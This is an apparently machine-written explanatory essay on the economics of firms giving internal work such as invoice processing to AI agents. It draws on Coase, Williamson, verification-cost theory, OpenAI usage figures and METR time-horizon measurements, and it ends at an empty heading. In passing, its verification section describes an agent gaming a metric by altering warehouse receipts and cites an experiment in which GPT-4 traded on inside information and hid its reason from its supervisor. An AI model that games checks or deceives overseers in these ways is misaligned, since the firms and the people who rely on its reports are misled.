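# AI agents doing internal work in firms: accountability, liability and oversight

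## Why firms exist, and what it means to give an AI agent internal work

An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a company's email, databases or payment system. Firms now give AI agents internal work, meaning tasks for the firm's own operations rather than for the products and services it offers customers. Examples include paying suppliers' bills, writing the firm's own software, screening job applicants and preparing reports for the board. Employees used to do all of this, and firms, courts and regulators gradually developed ways to check their work, decide who answers for a mistake and find out afterwards what happened. In developing most of these, they assumed that a person would do the task.

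Since the 1930s, economists have studied why a firm does work itself when it could buy the same work from someone else. The resulting theory explains why so much work is done under a manager's direction. It also helps in working out what a firm keeps and what it gives up when it hands the work to software.

### Coase's question

In the standard picture of a market economy, prices coordinate work. If welders earn more in one town than in another, welders move there until the gap closes, without anyone telling them to. Ronald Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that this picture fails inside a company, where a workman who moves from one department to another goes "because he is ordered to do so". Coase called firms "islands of conscious power", a phrase he borrowed from the economist D. H. Robertson, and asked why firms exist if prices could organise production unaided, as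 economists believed.

His answer was that using prices has a cost. For example, a pump manufacturer that wants to buy a metal housing made to its own design must find out which foundries can make it and what they charge, bargain, and sign a contract. It must repeat much of this for the next order. Economists call the costs of these steps transaction costs, which also include the costs of monitoring and enforcing the contract. A long contract avoids some of the repetition, but the manufacturer must then state today what it will want in three years, which it does not know.

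Employment avoids this difficulty. An employee agrees to obey the employer's directions in return for a wage, within limits set by the contract, and the employer can decide the details later. A pump manufacturer with its own foundry can tell the staff which housing to cast this week.

Coase argued that one enormous firm does not make everything because directing work inside a firm also has costs, which rise as the firm grows. Managers have more to organise, and they make more mistakes about where people and equipment would be most useful. Some people also prefer to work in or run a small business, so a large one may have to pay more to hire them. A firm therefore expands until organising one more transaction internally costs as much as carrying it out on the open market, or as much as it would cost another firm to organise it.

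New technology shifts this balance, but not always in the same direction. Coase expected the telephone and the telegraph to make firms larger because they make it cheaper to manage people at a distance. He added that most inventions also lower the cost of using markets, so the effect on firm size depends on which cost falls further. He also noticed that governments often treat the two ways of organising differently. For example, a sales tax applies when the manufacturer buys the housing from a foundry, but not when one of its departments passes the same housing to another.

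### Williamson's additions

Critics complained that Coase's "transaction costs" could explain any outcome after the fact, because he had not shown how to tell in advance which transactions would be costly on the market. Oliver Williamson, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of his career addressing this problem. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) compares transaction costs to friction in a machine. A transaction occurs when a good or service passes from one separable stage of activity to the next, and the friction consists of the misunderstandings, delays and conflicts that hinder the transfer.

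Williamson started from two assumptions about people. The first is bounded rationality, an idea he took from Herbert Simon. People try to act rationally, but they can foresee and work out only so much, so every complex contract has gaps. The second is opportunism, which Williamson (1979), in *Transaction-Cost Economics*, defined as self-interest seeking "with guile", for instance by misleading a trading partner. He assumed only that people cannot easily tell beforehand who will cheat, not that everyone cheats equally. The theory needs both assumptions because, if people could rely on each other to fill the gaps fairly, the gaps would do little harm and a general promise to behave responsibly would be a sufficient contract.

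Whether the gaps matter in practice depends mainly on asset specificity, the degree to which an investment loses value outside one particular relationship. One of Williamson's illustrations is a specialised component bought from an outside supplier, and the pump housing fits it well. Ten foundries might bid for the work at the start. The winner then builds moulds that fit only this housing, and its staff learn the quirks of the design. The two firms now depend on each other, because the foundry cannot sell the moulds for much and the manufacturer cannot switch to another foundry without paying for new ones.

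Suppose that in the second year the manufacturer wants a thicker wall on the housing. The contract does not cover the change. Both sides would gain from it, but each wants as much of the gain as it can get, and the foundry may overstate what the new wall costs because the manufacturer has no good way to check. They haggle, or the manufacturer doesn't ask for the change and keeps the thinner wall. If one company owned both businesses, there would be no separate profits to fight over and a manager could order the change. The law largely defers to such orders.

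Two further attributes complete the scheme. Uncertainty means more changes that nobody foresaw. It matters little for standard bolts, since a dissatisfied buyer goes elsewhere, and a great deal once there are special moulds. Frequency matters because an elaborate arrangement costs money to set up, and only repeated purchases earn that money back. Williamson's 1979 paper matches kinds of purchase to ways of governing them, holding uncertainty at a middling level:

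| What the supplier must invest in | Occasional purchase | Recurring purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Standard equipment | Market | Market |
| Partly specialised equipment | Contract, with an outside arbitrator for disputes | Long-term contract between independent firms |
| Highly specialised equipment | Contract, with an outside arbitrator for disputes | One owner for both stages |

Economists call the last arrangement hierarchy, meaning that managers coordinate work inside a firm by giving instructions. Williamson later added the hybrid, a general type between market and hierarchy that includes long-term partnerships and joint ventures.

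Hierarchy has its own drawbacks, which give another answer to Coase's puzzle of why there isn't a single enormous firm. Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, argued that a firm cannot make a binding promise to let a business it buys run exactly as before and step in only when that would help. If the pump manufacturer could make that promise when it bought the foundry, the combined firm would never do worse than the two separate ones. But the new owner controls the accounts and can shift the foundry's earnings to itself through depreciation charges and internal prices. The foundry's managers no longer own the equipment and may neglect it, and the neglect shows only later. Incentives therefore become weaker when the two firms merge.

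The evidence for the scheme is broad. In the lecture, Williamson counted more than 800 empirical tests by 2006 and reported that they mostly supported the theory, relying on reviews by other scholars. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites a review of 191 articles on the outsourcing of information systems, which is closer to office work. The review found that asset specificity, strategic importance and uncertainty were the most consistent predictors of how firms chose to govern that work. The scheme predicts whether a transaction takes place inside or outside a firm, but it offers much less guidance on how managers should divide internal work between people and machines.

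### Which AI agents do internal work

Economists and lawyers use the word "agent" for anyone who acts on behalf of another, whom they call the principal. An accounts clerk is the firm's agent in this sense. The term "AI agent" is narrower. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes AI agents as systems that take general instructions and then form and carry out complex plans by themselves.

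*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveys 30 widely used products. To be included, a product had to do most of a task without continuous input from its user and reliably make at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction. It also had to be able to change things in its surroundings, not just converse, and to cope with new tasks and vague instructions. Thirteen of the 30 were platforms for automating business processes. The index leaves out products for a single domain, so software that only handles invoices would not qualify, though it is still an AI agent in the wider sense if it plans its steps and uses tools to carry them out.

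The same software can be used in three business arrangements that are easy to confuse. When a firm's own AI agent pays the firm's suppliers, it does internal work. When an AI agent on the firm's website answers a customer's question about a bill, it is part of a service, and the person it answers is an outsider with a customer's rights. The firm might also pay a bookkeeping company to handle its bills, and the bookkeeper might use AI agents to do it. In Coase's terms, the firm has then bought the work on the market, and it controls that work through its contract with the bookkeeper. The firm may not know that an AI agent is involved.

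However, internal work by an AI agent is seldom wholly internal. The company that builds an AI model or agent is its developer, the firm that puts it to work is the deployer, and the two are usually different companies. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed at the end of 2025 relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. The deployer in effect rents the model. Klotz counts software that a firm develops in-house with AI as a hybrid in Williamson's sense, because the firm owns the code but depends on someone else's AI infrastructure.

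Work and responsibility can end up in different places, for example when a firm rents the model. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) uses the term "accountability boundary" for the place where responsibility, evidence, review and sign-off lie, which need not be where the work is done.

### An invoice arrives

Approving and paying a supplier's invoice is among the most ordinary kinds of internal work. An employee in the accounts department receives an invoice for 40 pump housings. She checks it against the purchase order, which shows how many the firm ordered and at what price, and the goods receipt, which shows how many the warehouse received. Accountants call this three-way matching. If the three documents agree, an authorized person approves the invoice and, in a well-run firm, a different person releases the payment. If the warehouse counted only 36, the employee has to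 find out why before the firm pays.

An AI agent can take over any part of this chain. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate AI agents for capturing the invoice, matching it to the order within set tolerances, handling exceptions, settling disputes with the supplier, proposing tax codes and flagging signs of fraud before payment. *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a collection of test tasks for AI agents, includes one that closely follows the clerk's job. The agent receives six invoices and must compare them line by line with orders and receipts, enter only the fully matching ones in the books, and report every discrepancy in the others.

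Variants of the task add problems familiar to clerks. In one, the warehouse has rejected some units, so an invoice no longer matches the corrected receipt. In another, the accounting system returns "submitted" for the first entry, and only the ledger shows what happened to it.

How much the employee still does can vary widely. She might use the AI agent to read the bills and do the rest herself. She might approve each payment it prepares, or only watch as it approves and pays. However the work is divided, somebody bears the verification cost, the cost of finding out whether the work is correct and fit to rely on.

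### Accountability, internal control, liability and visibility

These four words have different meanings, though people often use them interchangeably. Suppose one of the invoices is forged, with a real supplier's name and a criminal's bank account, and the firm pays it.

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government, Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a particular person or body, which he calls a forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The head of accounts is accountable in this sense because she must explain the forged invoice to the finance director and could lose her job over it.

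Internal control is the set of procedures a firm uses to keep its operations, records and legal compliance reliable. The standard definition comes from COSO, a committee of American accounting and finance associations. It describes a process that a firm's board, managers and other staff carry out to provide reasonable but not absolute assurance. Here the control might be a rule that somebody phones the supplier before the firm pays into a new bank account.

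Liability is legal responsibility for a harm or a breach of duty. A court can order the liable party to pay compensation, and some laws add fines. If the real supplier has still not received its money, liability determines whether the firm must pay again and whether it can recover the loss from anyone else.

Visibility is what an outside authority can learn about how a firm made a decision, and how the authority can learn it. For the forged invoice, visibility depends on which records exist, whether they show who or what approved the payment and why, and whether a tax inspector or the police can obtain them.

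Internal control thus operates mostly before a payment is made, while accountability mostly concerns what has already happened. Liability may be one of the consequences that an accountable party faces, but it can arise even when nobody inside the firm has behaved badly. Sound controls sometimes fail, so the supplier may have a good claim even though every employee followed the rules. Visibility can also exist without accountability. Bovens makes this point about open government, where publishing information helps those who hold officials to account but does not by itself oblige anyone to scrutinise it. A firm could likewise keep a complete record of every payment its AI agent made, open to any inspector who asked, and never have to explain any of them.

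## Which tasks firms give to AI agents

A firm that needs its suppliers' invoices matched and paid can give the work to an employee, a bookkeeping company or an AI agent. Coase and Williamson explained how firms choose between employees and outside suppliers. The mix of costs is different with an AI agent, and checking the work can cost the firm more than having the agent do it.

### Employee, supplier or AI agent

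A firm pays an employee on quiet days as well as busy ones, and it also pays to recruit, train and supervise her. In return, it can move her to other work without a new contract. She learns things that nobody writes down, for example that one foundry bills separately for pallets, or that the warehouse records Friday's deliveries on Monday. She also checks for errors as she works, because matching an invoice to an order and a receipt shows her whether they agree.

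A firm that hires a bookkeeping company pays a fee and has transaction costs. The company is responsible under the contract for its mistakes, and software cannot be. Routine bookkeeping resembles Williamson's standard goods, so buying it works well, but it works less well if the bookkeeper must first learn an unusual accounting system.

An AI agent may cost only cents per invoice, and the firm can run many copies at the end of the month and none the next day. But somebody has to connect it to the accounting system, decide what it may do there, and write down what the employee knows about the habits of the foundry and the warehouse. Since no person has compared the three documents, somebody also has to decide whether to check the agent's results.

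### Why checking matters more as doing gets cheaper

In an invented example, a clerk processes an invoice for $6 and a colleague reviews it for $2, so the review makes up a quarter of the $8 total. If an AI agent does the clerk's part for $0.30, the total falls to $2.30 and the review makes up 87% of it. Cutting the agent's price by a further 90% would save only 27 cents, while halving the cost of the review would save a dollar.

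In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu build a theory of the whole economy. They argue that computing power keeps lowering the cost of doing tasks, while checking the work takes human time, which stays scarce. They say this also explains why the first AI products to catch on were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds.

Their theory starts from two formulas, which in words are:

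*Cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)*

*Cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience*

Complexity here means roughly how many things one must measure to get the task right. Matching an invoice requires a few numbers, while choosing a business strategy depends on many facts that nobody has recorded. Available knowledge includes public information and the firm's own data. More computing power or more data makes every task cheaper to automate.

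The feedback delay is the time it takes to learn whether a piece of work is good. Programmers learn of some errors within milliseconds, when the computer rejects their code, but an investor in young companies may wait years to learn whether a choice was good. Catalini and colleagues count the whole delay, not just the time spent checking, because an error can do damage until someone finds it. Experts can check work faster because they can often foresee how it will turn out, but they also charge more. If a reviewer with twice the experience earns two and a half times as much, each check costs 25% more even though it takes half as long.

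A firm automates a task when automating it costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It can afford to check the task when checking costs less than the firm's verification budget, which is the most it would pay to be safe. These two tests sort all work into four zones.

| Zone | Cost to automate | Cost to verify | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial Zone | Low | Affordable | Matching an invoice with its order and receipt |
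| Runaway Risk Zone | Low | Too high | Writing a ten-year demand forecast for the board |
| Human Artisan Zone | High | Affordable | Repairing a leaking casting machine |
| Pure Tacit Zone | High | Too high | Choosing the next chief executive |

Tasks differ in how easily an AI agent can do them and how easily the firm can check the result. An agent can write a demand forecast with charts in an hour, but the board will not know for years whether it was right. A second team could redo the analysis, but few boards would pay that much for one report. Repairing a leaking casting machine takes skilled manual work, and anyone can see afterwards whether it still leaks. When a firm chooses a chief executive, much of what matters about a candidate is never recorded as data, and people may still disagree a decade later about whether someone else would have done better.

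Catalini and colleagues use two measures to summarize a firm's tasks. The verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that AI agents can do for less than a person's wage and that people can affordably check. The measurability gap is the proportion that AI agents can affordably do minus the proportion that people can affordably check. For example, suppose a firm has ten tasks of equal size. If AI agents can affordably do seven, people can affordably check five, and four meet both conditions, the verifiable share is 40% and the measurability gap is 20 percentage points (70% minus 50%).

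This gap can differ from the size of the hidden risk, although the paper treats them as the same. In the example, three of the ten tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check, so the Runaway Risk Zone covers 30% of the firm's work. The gap is smaller because it subtracts the one task that people can check but AI agents cannot do cheaply. A firm with a lot of skilled repair work could have a gap of zero and still rely on many reports that nobody has checked. A manager who wants to know the danger should therefore count the tasks in the Runaway Risk Zone.

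### When it pays a firm not to check

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to use AI agents in the Runaway Risk Zone anyway, and they argue that each firm will be acting rationally. The firm keeps the savings, its competitors are under the same pressure to automate, and part of the harm from errors falls on other people. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality. Catalini and colleagues call this one the "Trojan Horse" externality because bad work enters the economy looking like good work.

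Suppose, for example, that an AI agent costs $0.30 per invoice and that one invoice in a hundred is wrong. Suppose also that a check by a person costs $2 and catches every error, which overstates how reliable human reviewers are.

Suppose an AI agent costs a firm 30 cents per invoice and gets 1% of invoices wrong, and checking an invoice costs $2. If an error costs the firm $150, unchecked errors cost an average of $1.50 per invoice. The total is then $1.80 per invoice without checking and $2.30 with it, so the firm should not check. If an error costs $400, the total is $4.30 without checking and still $2.30 with it, so the firm should check. The firm pays the agent's 30 cents either way, so checking saves money only if an error costs more than $200, which is the $2 cost of a check divided by the 1% error rate.

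Now suppose each error does $400 of harm, of which the firm bears only $150. The rest might fall on a small supplier that waits months for its money. Each invoice then costs the firm $1.80 without the check and $2.30 with it, so the firm skips the check and saves 50 cents per invoice, while outsiders lose an average of $2.50. The firm would check if it bore more than half of the harm, so its decision depends on how liability law divides the loss.

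The example also shows that a task's zone depends on how much of the loss the firm bears, as well as on technology. This firm would pay at most $1.50 for a check, the average loss that the check would save it. If it had to bear the full $400 loss, it would pay up to $4, so the $2 check would be worth buying. The invoice would then move from the Runaway Risk Zone to the Safe Industrial Zone, even with the same software and reviewers.

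The theory is too pessimistic about unchecked work. Its equation for output counts only the verified share of AI agents' work as useful and treats the rest as wasteful or harmful. But in the invoice example, 99% of the unchecked payments are correct, and those suppliers get their money whether or not anyone checks. When an error does $150 of harm and the firm bears all of it, skipping the check is the right decision for everyone. Unchecked work becomes a problem for society when errors do a lot of harm and someone other than the firm bears it.

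Checking becomes even less worthwhile as AI agents become more reliable. If only one invoice in a thousand is wrong, the threshold rises from $200 to $2,000, and few firms would review ordinary bills. That's mostly good news, since the average harm at $400 per error falls from $4 to 40 cents per invoice. The exception is a rare disaster, such as a one-in-a-million error that costs $10 million. It adds $10 to the expected cost of every invoice, which easily justifies a $2 check. Yet a firm with 50,000 invoices a year would more likely than not go ten years without seeing such an error, so its managers could easily conclude that the checks were a waste.

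### Can checking get faster?

Catalini and colleagues predict that the measurability gap will widen. This follows closely from their formulas, in which more computing power lowers the cost to automate but not the cost to verify.

This is partly a matter of definition. Once a machine can carry out a check, such as a standard software test, the paper counts that check as ordinary execution. "Verification" then means only the checking that people still have to do, so by definition machines never speed it up. The amount of checking left for people matters in practice, and it varies greatly. Three-way matching is itself a check, and software can compare the three sets of numbers. People are left with harder questions, such as whether the warehouse really received what its receipt shows.

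A firm can also check fewer invoices. Suppose ten of 1,000 invoices are wrong, and a simple rule picks out 100 for review, such as those with a new bank account or an unusual amount. If those 100 include eight of the ten errors, checking them costs $200, the two missed errors cost the firm $150 each, and the AI agent costs $300. The total is $0.80 per invoice, compared with $1.80 with no checks and $2.30 with a check on every invoice. Even a firm that bears only $150 of each $400 loss would therefore review the risky invoices, although each check takes as long as before. Outsiders would lose $500, compared with $2,500 if the firm checked nothing.

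The paper lists three things that could close the gap: tools that condense an AI agent's behaviour into signals an expert can read quickly, simulated practice that trains reviewers faster, and AI systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when oversight is weak. It claims that checking will not keep up unless firms and governments invest in it, which is easier to defend than a claim that checking cannot improve.

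Checking a random sample works well for frequent, similar tasks. If 1% of invoices are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. But a good result on one kind of task may not carry over to another. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes AI models that match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. An error-free sample of domestic invoices is therefore weak evidence that an agent handles foreign-currency invoices correctly, so the firm needs a separate sample for each kind.

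Having a second AI agent do the checking would require no human time, but Catalini and colleagues warn that it can create false confidence, because two similar models are likely to miss the same things. If the AI agent that pays the bills accepts a forged letterhead, a reviewer built on the same model may accept it too. Errors are also not always random. An AI agent scored on the number of unmatched invoices could improve its score by altering the warehouse receipts, and a check that only compares documents would not catch this. The paper cites a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which GPT-4, acting as a stock trader in a simulated company, traded illegally on inside information and hid the reason from its supervisor.

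AI models also do less well at checks that call for judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tests date from November 2026.

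Experienced reviewers may also become scarcer. People learn to spot a bad invoice by processing thousands of good ones, and Catalini and colleagues argue that automating junior work removes this training, a problem they call the Missing Junior Loop. They also argue that experts who correct an AI agent supply the data that later enables AI to replace them. As evidence, they cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and co-authors, which found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced people's work, while employment held up where AI mostly assisted them. These figures fit the argument, but a shortage of experts would take years to appear, and simulated practice might prevent it.

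The premise that checking cannot get much faster therefore looks weak for high-volume records such as invoices, but much stronger for forecasts, strategy papers and other work whose quality takes judgement or years to assess.

### What AI agents do inside one firm

If the theory is right, firms should give AI agents work whose results appear quickly and keep work whose results appear late. OpenAI has published detailed figures on how its own researchers use agents, which break internal work down by type and length. OpenAI is far from a typical firm, since it builds the software and its researchers are expert users.

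OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sorted the output of the company's AI agents into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. In January 2026, most of the output was code for experiments and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of training runs, the long computations that produce a new model. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. This roughly matches the theory's prediction, because broken code often fails at once, while it can take months to discover that a research direction is poor.

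A November sequel with the subtitle *The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often AI agents finished a task without human help. The tasks are grouped by how long they would take a person:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that from August 1 to October 18, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned, so the rise in success rates does not reflect ability alone.

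Even at these success rates, delegating a task can save time if failures are easy to spot. Suppose an AI agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task. If a researcher spends 20 minutes briefing the agent and checking its result, and does the task herself when it fails, she needs just under two hours on average. Delegation saves her time as long as briefing and checking take less than about 83 minutes. This calculation ignores the price of the agent and assumes she can tell when it has failed.

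The difference between task types fits the theory less well. Code that runs models for users is measurable work, since one can test whether it runs and how fast, while monitoring a training run is closer to oversight. On a simple reading of the theory, AI agents should do better at the code, but they did far worse. Ease of measurement evidently isn't enough for AI agents to do a task well. Part of the difficulty may be that this kind of code has to fit a large existing system.

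Catalini and colleagues describe a "sandwich" in which people set the goal, machines do the work, and people check the outcome. At OpenAI, people also intervened during the work, at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the six months before the September report. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are the ones most likely to belong in the Runaway Risk Zone.

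Spending on AI has been high even though execution is cheap. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI per day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September, according to EconoTimes. Over 250 working days, that would come to $600,000. OpenAI does not charge itself list prices, but an outside firm with the same usage could face a bill per researcher larger than most salaries. In response to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the AI agents.

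Staff in an accounts department are less practised with AI agents than staff in a research laboratory, and they cannot test a payment the way a programmer tests code. But their tasks are shorter and far more alike, so the same instructions and samples cover more of the work.

AI agents take over some work that employees never did. Catalini and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Hui and co-authors that found lower demand for freelance writing and coding. A firm that replaces freelancers with an AI agent brings the task inside the firm in Coase's sense, without hiring anyone. But AI agents may also make suppliers easier to use. The paper also cites Shahidi and co-authors, who argue that agents reduce the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. Like Coase's telephone, AI agents could therefore make firms larger or smaller.

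Employees sometimes decide for themselves to give tasks to AI. The management scholar Ethan Mollick calls those who do so without telling their managers "secret cyborgs". An accounts clerk who does this saves her own time, but the firm bears the losses from any errors. The firm also cannot decide how carefully to check the work, because it doesn't know she is using an AI agent. One party can therefore benefit from an agent while another bears the losses, within a firm as well as between the firm and its suppliers.

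### Longer tasks on tests than at work

Tests suggest that AI models could take over much longer tasks than OpenAI's researchers currently give them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's latest measurements of time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months.

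The speed of improvement is better established than the length of task agents can complete. ErnestScribbler, in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the human times were systematically wrong, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. Such tests also include few long tasks. METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 would take a person an estimated eight hours or more.

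In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam compared test results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. His estimates, derived from METR's chart and the models' general capability scores, were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough because the companies and METR choose tasks and judge success differently. Even so, the measurement error that ErnestScribbler found is too small to explain a factor of 33 by itself.

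The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained and come with full instructions, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with an existing system. The paper therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project. An experienced employee might need much less time. When a firm compares an AI agent with its own staff, it has to include the time it takes to tell the agent what the staff already know.

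### The cost of passing on context

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) defines "contextual transaction cost" as the cost of making a task's context usable across boundaries within a group of AI agents. The measure adds up six items for each step: computing and delay, the handoff itself, details lost in summaries, shifts in meaning, checking, and governing the agents, for instance by deciding what each may do. The definition concerns AI agents working with one another, but most of these items also arise when an employee briefs an AI agent or takes over its half-finished work.

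Liu simulated 8,000 office tasks and ran each one with AI agents organised in seven different ways. Chains of specialists, hierarchies with a manager and committees all did worse than a single AI agent. Groups with a shared memory did better, and so did a system that changed its structure to suit the task. Efficiency was 91% lower in the quarter of cases with the highest context costs than in the quarter with the lowest. Part of that difference comes from how Liu defines efficiency, which divides quality and success by a total that includes context costs.

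Liu also tested real models on software repair, long documents, legal review and research summaries. With commercial models, a single AI agent averaged 92 points for quality and 81 for efficiency. A group with a shared memory scored slightly higher on quality, at 94, but only 45 on efficiency. Each arrangement had only 12 runs, and the models were small, so the results are suggestive at best. Still, they give a firm some reason for caution before it splits invoice processing among separate AI agents for capture, matching, exceptions and tax codes. If the AI agent that reads the invoice leaves the note about pallets out of its summary, the matching agent will report a discrepancy that doesn't exist, and a person will have to sort it out.

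Williamson's point about frequency also applies to the work of giving an AI agent context. An hour spent writing down how the foundry bills for pallets is worthwhile if the agent will use those notes for hundreds of invoices. In a one-off dispute with the same foundry, the agent could draft the letter in seconds, but someone would first have to explain two years of phone calls to it. The employee who made those calls may be quicker to write the letter herself.

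## Whether the work and the responsibility for it stay inside the firm

AI agents, like the telephone in Coase's example, could make it cheaper both to manage work inside a firm and to buy it from outside, and economists disagree about which effect will be larger. Some expect firms to buy more work from outside and shrink. Others expect headquarters to take over decisions that local managers and independent businesses make today. In both cases, responsibility for a piece of work may stay where it was after the work moves.

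### The case for smaller firms

Much of the cost of using a market comes from office work. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents will make this work dramatically cheaper, and they expect this to significantly change what firms make and what they buy. Under Coase's theory, if buying gets cheaper and managing does not, firms buy more and do less themselves. The chapter by Shahidi and colleagues is mainly about consumers, and one of its five authors works at Amazon.

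A pump manufacturer that used to ask three foundries for a quote could have an AI agent ask 200. The agent can also start months earlier and bargain with many foundries at once, while a human buyer wants to finish negotiating because her time is scarce. But the foundries would have to deal with all the enquiries. Shahidi and colleagues describe this problem in hiring, where customised applications that take little effort to produce can flood employers and make it harder to find the right candidate. Sellers may also respond by making their prices harder to compare. Easier searching does little about asset specificity, because the manufacturer still depends on its foundry once the moulds are made.

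In *The Headless Firm*, Klein and Wieczorek (2026) make a more detailed case, predicting that firms in some industries will leave most of the execution of their work to a market of small, specialised AI agents. As they disclose in the paper, they have a commercial interest in this prediction because they founded Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of business.

Their argument starts with the work of connecting providers. If 20 providers each connect directly to all the others, somebody has to build and maintain 190 links (20 × 19 ÷ 2). If they all use a shared protocol, a common technical standard for exchanging requests and results, each connects once and 20 links are enough. Adding a 21st provider would take 20 new links in the first case and one in the second.

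The figure of 190 is a worst case, in which each of the 20 providers connects to every other. Invoices mostly move in sequence, from reading to matching to approval to payment, and 20 providers in sequence need only 19 links. The protocol saves the most when any provider might have to work with any other.

Klein and Wieczorek then add up three costs:

*Total cost = connecting the providers + checking the tasks + governing the tasks*

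Governing includes audits and policy checks. They assume that its cost depends only on the number of tasks, so it is the same with or without a protocol. Once a protocol has made connections cheap, the result depends on the cost of checking, which for one task is:

*Cost of checking = b × k^γ + d × q × k²*

Here *k* is the number of providers that work on the task, and *q* is the share of them whose results must agree. The costs of the two kinds of check are *b* and *d*. The exponent γ (gamma) is below 1 if the firm can reuse tests for many providers, so that each extra provider adds less checking than the last.

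Suppose that *b* and *d* are both 1, γ is 0.5 and half of the providers' results must agree. With four providers, the first part of the cost is 2 and the second is 8. With eight, the first part rises to 2.8 and the second to 32. Splitting a task among many providers therefore adds little to the cost if the firm can check each result separately, but a lot if the results have to fit together.

Invoice processing includes both kinds of work. The firm can check whether a provider read an invoice correctly by looking at the invoice. But the ledger, the payment and the tax return must all show the same amount, so if three providers handle them, somebody has to reconcile them. For this reason, Klein and Wieczorek expect little change in core ledgers and payment settlement. By their reasoning, a firm might let outside AI agents read invoices and propose entries, but it would keep tight control over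 what enters the books.

They admit that they assumed γ is below 1 rather than deriving it, and their evidence so far is anecdotal. A larger gap is that the formula doesn't specify who owns the providers. A provider could be another company or another department in the same firm, and a protocol makes both easier to connect. The formula can therefore explain why a firm would divide its work into modules, but not why it would stop owning them.

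Klein and Wieczorek also argue that whether firms break up depends on how fast knowledge goes out of date. A specialist in legal research can spread the cost of keeping up with new rules over hundreds of clients, while a firm that does its own research pays the whole cost. They therefore expect firms to break up in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as medicine, law, compliance and software. In logistics, manufacturing and routine transaction processing, they expect AI to favour larger firms. Matching invoices is routine transaction processing, so their theory gives a firm little reason to outsource it. Choosing tax codes is a better candidate for outsourcing because the rules keep changing.

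Even where firms break up, power may not spread out. Whoever runs the shared protocol could start deciding which providers get work and what they pay for access. Klein and Wieczorek predict a few enormous coordinating companies and a great many tiny specialists, with few integrated firms in between.

### The case for larger firms

Hadfield and Koh point out that the usual obstacles to a firm's growth come from people, who pass on information slowly and cannot put everything they know into words. Most people would also rather not work, so managers have to watch them. AI agents can exchange information almost instantly, and developers can, at least in principle, design them not to shirk. Firms could then grow larger before reaching the limit Coase described, the rising cost of organising one more transaction. Williamson's argument about mergers would also be somewhat weaker, because he expected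 a foundry's managers to neglect the equipment once they no longer owned it, and an AI agent that schedules the maintenance never owned it.

Larger firms may also have an advantage because each invoice that an AI agent processes produces data that can improve it, and the firm can copy the improvement to every other AI agent it runs. Skills learned in one industry may carry over to another. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2023 model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling organisational costs cause a sudden switch from many specialised firms to a few that span many industries. They add that large firms do not necessarily have market power, and that market power does not always harm consumers.

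Their chapter also gives reasons for doubt. People may find AI agents harder to control or work with than other people, because nobody fully understands how the agents reach decisions or can be sure what goals they pursue. Copies of one AI agent also make the same mistakes. A clerk who misreads a German supplier's decimal comma makes a few bad entries before a colleague notices, but if the AI agent has the same weakness, every plant in the company may make the same error on the same day.

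### Headquarters and the local manager

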